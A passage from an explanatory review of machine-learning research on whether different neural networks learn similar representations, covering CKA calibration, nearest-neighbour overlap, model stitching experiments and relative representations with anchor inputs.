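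This objection is serious, but it may not explain all of the results. Gröger and colleagues also tested a debiased version of CKA, whose average chance level is zero in every layer. Its correlation with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, a drop that is harder to explain by differences in chance level between layers.

You and colleagues examined the shortest tree of links that connects every input in the dataset. They found growing agreement between models on this tree, and that trend also survived calibration. However, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the models they studied. Most of the apparently global agreement is therefore agreement about nearest neighbours.

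Neighbour overlap also has a weakness, because it depends on how many inputs one compares. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested it on much larger collections of images and captions, some with a million or more. With more candidates, the vision model and the language model each found a better match for a given input, but often no longer the same one, so the overlap fell sharply when the number of neighbours stayed fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to the input in a larger collection. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed roughly stable. The models seem to agree more on broad neighbourhoods than on exact neighbours.

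Whether better models are more alike also depends on the similarity index. Bangachev and colleagues point out that "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" links performance to similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even between models of the same modality. This can be consistent with the correlation of 0.86 that Gröger and colleagues found before calibration, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how far.

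## Joining parts of different networks: stitching and relative representations

A similarity index compares two networks' activations, but a high score does not guarantee that either network could use the other's activations. Model stitching tests this directly by connecting the first part of network A to the last part of network B through a small stitching layer. Researchers train only this layer, usually on B's original task. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus B's own error. If B misclassifies 7% of test images and the combined network misclassifies 9%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that B's later layers work better with A's early layers than with B's own.

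The stitching layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of the channels at each position but cannot combine information from different positions.

### Early and late layers

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014; conference version 2015), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, kept the last part of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its first layers with those of three similar networks. One had trained on ImageNet, one on the scene photographs of Places, and one on a mixture of the two. AlexNet's own top-1 error was 43%. The stitched networks had these errors:

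| Layers replaced | From ImageNet network | From mixture network | From Places network |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv1 to conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv1 to conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv1 to conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv1 to conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer the error was over 99%, about what one would get by guessing among 1,000 categories.

Huh and colleagues write that the two can be aligned "while maintaining good performance", which fairly describes the first two layers of the Places network. At conv5, however, the penalty is 22 points, compared with 7 for the other ImageNet network, so different training data made late layers much less compatible. Huh and colleagues also give the dataset as Places-365, which dates from 2017. The journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), credits the network to a 2014 paper, so it must have been trained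 on an earlier Places dataset.

### Seeds, objectives and labels

Bansal and colleagues tested networks that differed in many more ways. They started with pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The architectures included ResNets of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the stitching penalty was at most about 3 points, whichever layer they cut at. The result was similar for networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

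To vary the training objective, Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs by three different methods and stitched their early layers into a network trained on labels. The penalty was at most about 5 points. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10 with one of these methods, SimCLR, the penalty stayed within 3 points, about the same as between two seeds, while CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. They concluded that the two networks differ mainly in directions that don't matter for classification.

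Changing the training labels affected late layers more than early ones. Some networks were trained only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10% or 50% of their labels replaced by random ones. The first half of these networks' layers worked about as well in a standard CIFAR-10 network as that network's own layers. This was not true when all the labels were random.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high in later layers, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task. In early layers, however, the penalty was low even though the first network had learned nothing. Good results from early layers, such as the 43% at conv1 in the table above, may therefore be weak evidence of what the networks learned.

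### Better layers in weaker networks

Bansal and colleagues also tested the "more is better" prediction. They trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and stitched the early layers of each into the network trained on 10,000. The layers trained on 25,000 images improved that network. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. Layers trained for 160 epochs (passes through the data) also improved a network trained for 80.

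Bansal and colleagues use these results to argue against CKA. CKA between a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on 25,000 fell as low as 0, yet the second network's layers improved the first. CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two representations differ but not that one is better. They add that a penalty of 3 points has an obvious meaning, while the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 does not. They also note that shuffling the pixel positions in the same way for every image leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on.

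Stitching has practical limits. It requires training, and connecting different architectures requires choosing the stitching layer carefully. Bansal and colleagues mostly stitched networks of the same architecture and worked only with images.

None of these experiments tests whether larger networks are more alike. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues came closer in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), where they stitched pairs of ResNet-20 networks that differed only in seed, at several widths. The stitched networks kept most of their accuracy at the standard width and more of it at greater widths. This fits the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that CKA rises with width. But stitching layers between wider networks also have more trainable weights, which could account for some of the trend.

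### Good performance without a match

When a stitching layer is trained on the task, it only has to produce activations that lead the second network to the right answer. Those activations don't have to resemble the ones that network normally receives.

Lenc and Vedaldi's original paper contains a hint of this. In a related experiment inside a single network, they turned images upside down and trained a layer to compensate. From conv3 onwards, a layer trained on classification gave much lower classification error than one trained to reproduce the original activations, even though the latter reproduced them more closely.

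Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer. In "direct matching", they chose the linear map that brings network A's activations as close as possible to network B's, without using the task. In "task loss matching", they trained the layer on the output of the combined network. When they stitched together ResNet-20s trained from different random seeds, task loss matching gave nearly full accuracy at most layers. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others.

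They got the best results by starting from the direct match and then training on the task. This also avoided the poor solutions that Li and colleagues may have reached with their mapping layers. As the stitched network's performance improved, the stitching layer's output became less similar to B's own activations, as measured by CKA.

They also stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas the average between stitched ResNets from different seeds was 0.92. So a network can work well with activations whose CKA similarity to its own is lower than another network's. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that similarity of the kind CKA measures can bound the error after stitching. The self-stitching experiment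 shows that low error does not imply high CKA.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave another reason for doubt in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each into every block of the others. A late layer could feed almost any earlier layer of another network with high accuracy, though they had expected each layer to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. Early layers did not work in place of late ones. Perhaps late layers keep more detail about the image than people assume, or the stitching layer needs to pass on only the category. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest that the stitching layer may "hack" the second network with unnatural activations that still give the right answer. They compared the activations numerically to test this, but the result was inconclusive.

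### Stitching noise into a classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which they knew two networks used different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network learned to classify by shape, from digits on random backgrounds. Another was trained only on plain patches of colour, without digits. On images where colour and shape agreed, Smith and colleagues could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

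The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone, with a receiving network trained on greyscale digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the receiving network on its own task.

They then replaced the first network with random vectors, one for each category, and added noise to produce thousands of fake representations. When they stitched these into an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was under 5% at the first two cutting points but between 97% and 100% at the last four, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs. They also stitched the first part of an ImageNet network to the last part of a birdsong classifier, with ten kinds of image matched to ten kinds of bird. The birdsong network's own accuracy was 78%. The combined network reached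 88% when they cut just before the final layer, but scored below 78% at every earlier point.

Smith and colleagues argue that stitching works when the first network's representation is well clustered by category, because the stitching layer then only has to map each cluster to a region that the second network assigns the right label. Accuracy fell when they made the clusters noisier, which is consistent with this explanation. They reject a shared model of reality as an explanation for their results, since random noise has no such model. They also note that Huh and colleagues use stitching only as supporting evidence.

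In some of these tests, the receiving network never learned the task on which Smith and colleagues trained the stitching layer, so the tests go well beyond ordinary stitching. The first experiment with coloured digits does not have this problem. Bansal and colleagues' control used an untrained network, which doesn't sort images into clean clusters. The control therefore shows that a stitching layer can't create the clusters, but leaves open whether it can relabel existing ones.

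Stitching is most informative in middle layers, because the controls show that untrained networks do well in early layers and noise does well in late ones. This is uncertain, since Smith and colleagues trained their ImageNet stitches only briefly and think earlier layers might have worked with more training.

Clustering is a less convincing explanation when the output is more than a category, as in captioning, because describing a picture takes more than knowing which of ten groups it belongs to. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer and got good results in captioning images and answering questions about them. Smith and colleagues accept that the idea of a shared model is intuitive for captioning, but object to extending it to alignment in general.

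### Stricter kinds of stitching

One response is to go back to direct matching. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that task loss matching can rate a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself, and that direct matching avoids this. But direct matching may be too strict, because it penalises every difference in the activations, including those the rest of the network ignores. This may be why it sometimes failed even between networks trained from different seeds.

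In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) instead changed the images used to train the stitching layer. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activations in the first network as the original, although the two images may look nothing alike. They trained the stitching layer on the adjusted images, using the second network's response to them as the target, and then tested it on ordinary images.

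If both networks ignore the same features, the second network also responds to the adjusted image as it does to the original, and the stitching layer learns the usual mapping. If the first network uses only colour and the second uses only shape, the second responds to the adjusted image differently, and the stitching layer learns a mapping that fails on real images. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this method largely fixes the failures that Smith and colleagues found. The method also made ordinary networks look less similar to networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) than earlier stitching work had suggested. They tested ResNet-18 image classifiers, so it isn't known how Bansal and colleagues' wider results would change with this method.

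### Describing inputs by their neighbours

Joining networks without a stitching layer also avoids the risk that the layer will find a convenient input. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) replaced each network's activations with a description that should be the same in both networks.

They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and run them through the network. They then describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors. With *k* anchors, the relative representation of an input *x* is a list of *k* numbers:

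r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Here *x* and the *a*'s stand for the activations that the network gives to the input and the anchors.

Suppose a layer has two units, the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input is at (3, 4). The input's relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). If a second network rotates this arrangement by 90 degrees, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input is at (−4, 3). All the raw coordinates have changed, but the relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8). If the second network instead doubles the first unit's activations, the input is at (6, 4), the anchors still point along the axes, and the relative representation becomes (0.83, 0.55).

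Relative representations ignore rotations and changes in overall size, much as CKA does, but not uneven stretching, which a linear stitching layer could undo. Moschella and colleagues assume that training runs differ only by changes that preserve angles. If two networks work together through relative representations, that is evidence of a stricter kind of similarity than success with an ordinary stitching layer would show.

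### Word embeddings and graph networks

Moschella and colleagues first compared two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which represent each word as a list of numbers and were trained on different text. Across about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings was 0.01 in raw coordinates and 0.86 in relative ones, which used 300 anchors. The raw similarity was low mostly because each set's axes are arbitrary. The 0.86 would be weak evidence by itself, since unrelated words might also have similar relative representations, but a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The sets agreed less on a word's other neighbours. On average, only 34% to 39% of the words on either set's list of a word's ten nearest were on both lists.

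In another experiment, they trained about 2,000 networks to classify the nodes of Cora, a standard graph dataset, varying the seed, number of layers, training time and other settings. They compared each network with one accurate reference network. More accurate networks were more similar to the reference. Accuracy and similarity also rose together during training, with a mean correlation of 0.955 after they excluded networks that never reached 50% accuracy.

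This resembles the later finding by Huh and colleagues that more capable vision models are more alike. But all the networks learned the same task from the same small dataset, and the reference was a good network, so a network that had learned little was bound to differ from it. The experiment also provides no evidence about much larger networks.

### Stitching with no training

For stitching, Moschella and colleagues trained a new decoder, the last part of the combined network, on relative representations from one encoder. They then swapped in another encoder without further training. Lenc and Vedaldi instead reused the last part of an existing network.

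The best-known test of relative representations used four language models, each pretrained on one language. The decoder was a classifier that judged whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, so pairing an English decoder with a French encoder involved no translation or text generation. The decoder trained on English had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 90 with the English encoder, 83 with the Spanish one, 78 with the French one and 66 with the Japanese one. When raw activations were used instead, its scores with the three non-English encoders were between 44 and 54, about as good as guessing.

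The anchors for this test were English reviews and their machine translations. Moschella and colleagues also tried matching sentences from Wikipedia, which lowered the French score to 70 and left the Japanese one at 66. Both kinds of anchor require several hundred pairs of texts that mean the same thing. The result shows that these pairs are enough to relate the rest of the two spaces, at least for telling good reviews from bad, but not that the correspondence could be found from the representations alone.

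Performance also fell when Moschella and colleagues switched between English language models. They used two versions of BERT, along with ELECTRA and RoBERTa, all text encoders that predate large chatbots. With relative representations, the average F1 score for sorting questions by type fell from 88 with the original encoder to 76 with a different one. For predicting a review's exact star rating, it fell from 49 to 33. With raw activations, the scores after switching encoders were 21 and 19.

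The losses were larger for ImageNet. A decoder trained with ViT-base, a vision transformer, scored 79 with its own encoder, 48 with the smaller ViT-small and 31 with RexNet, a convolutional network. On CIFAR-100 images sorted into 20 broad categories, the same three combinations scored 92, 84 and 77. These encoders clearly share a good deal of structure, but the drop on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the assumption that their representations differ only by angle-preserving changes. Some of the loss may come from using too few anchors, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept improving as Moschella and colleagues added more.

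Smith and colleagues' objection about clusters also applies to some of these results. If two image encoders each represent every category with its own direction, a photograph of a dog will be close to the dog anchors and far from the others in both, even if one encoder recognises dogs by shape and the other by texture. Encoders trained on ImageNet labels could be compatible on ImageNet for this reason alone. The word embeddings are better evidence in this respect because they were trained without category labels.
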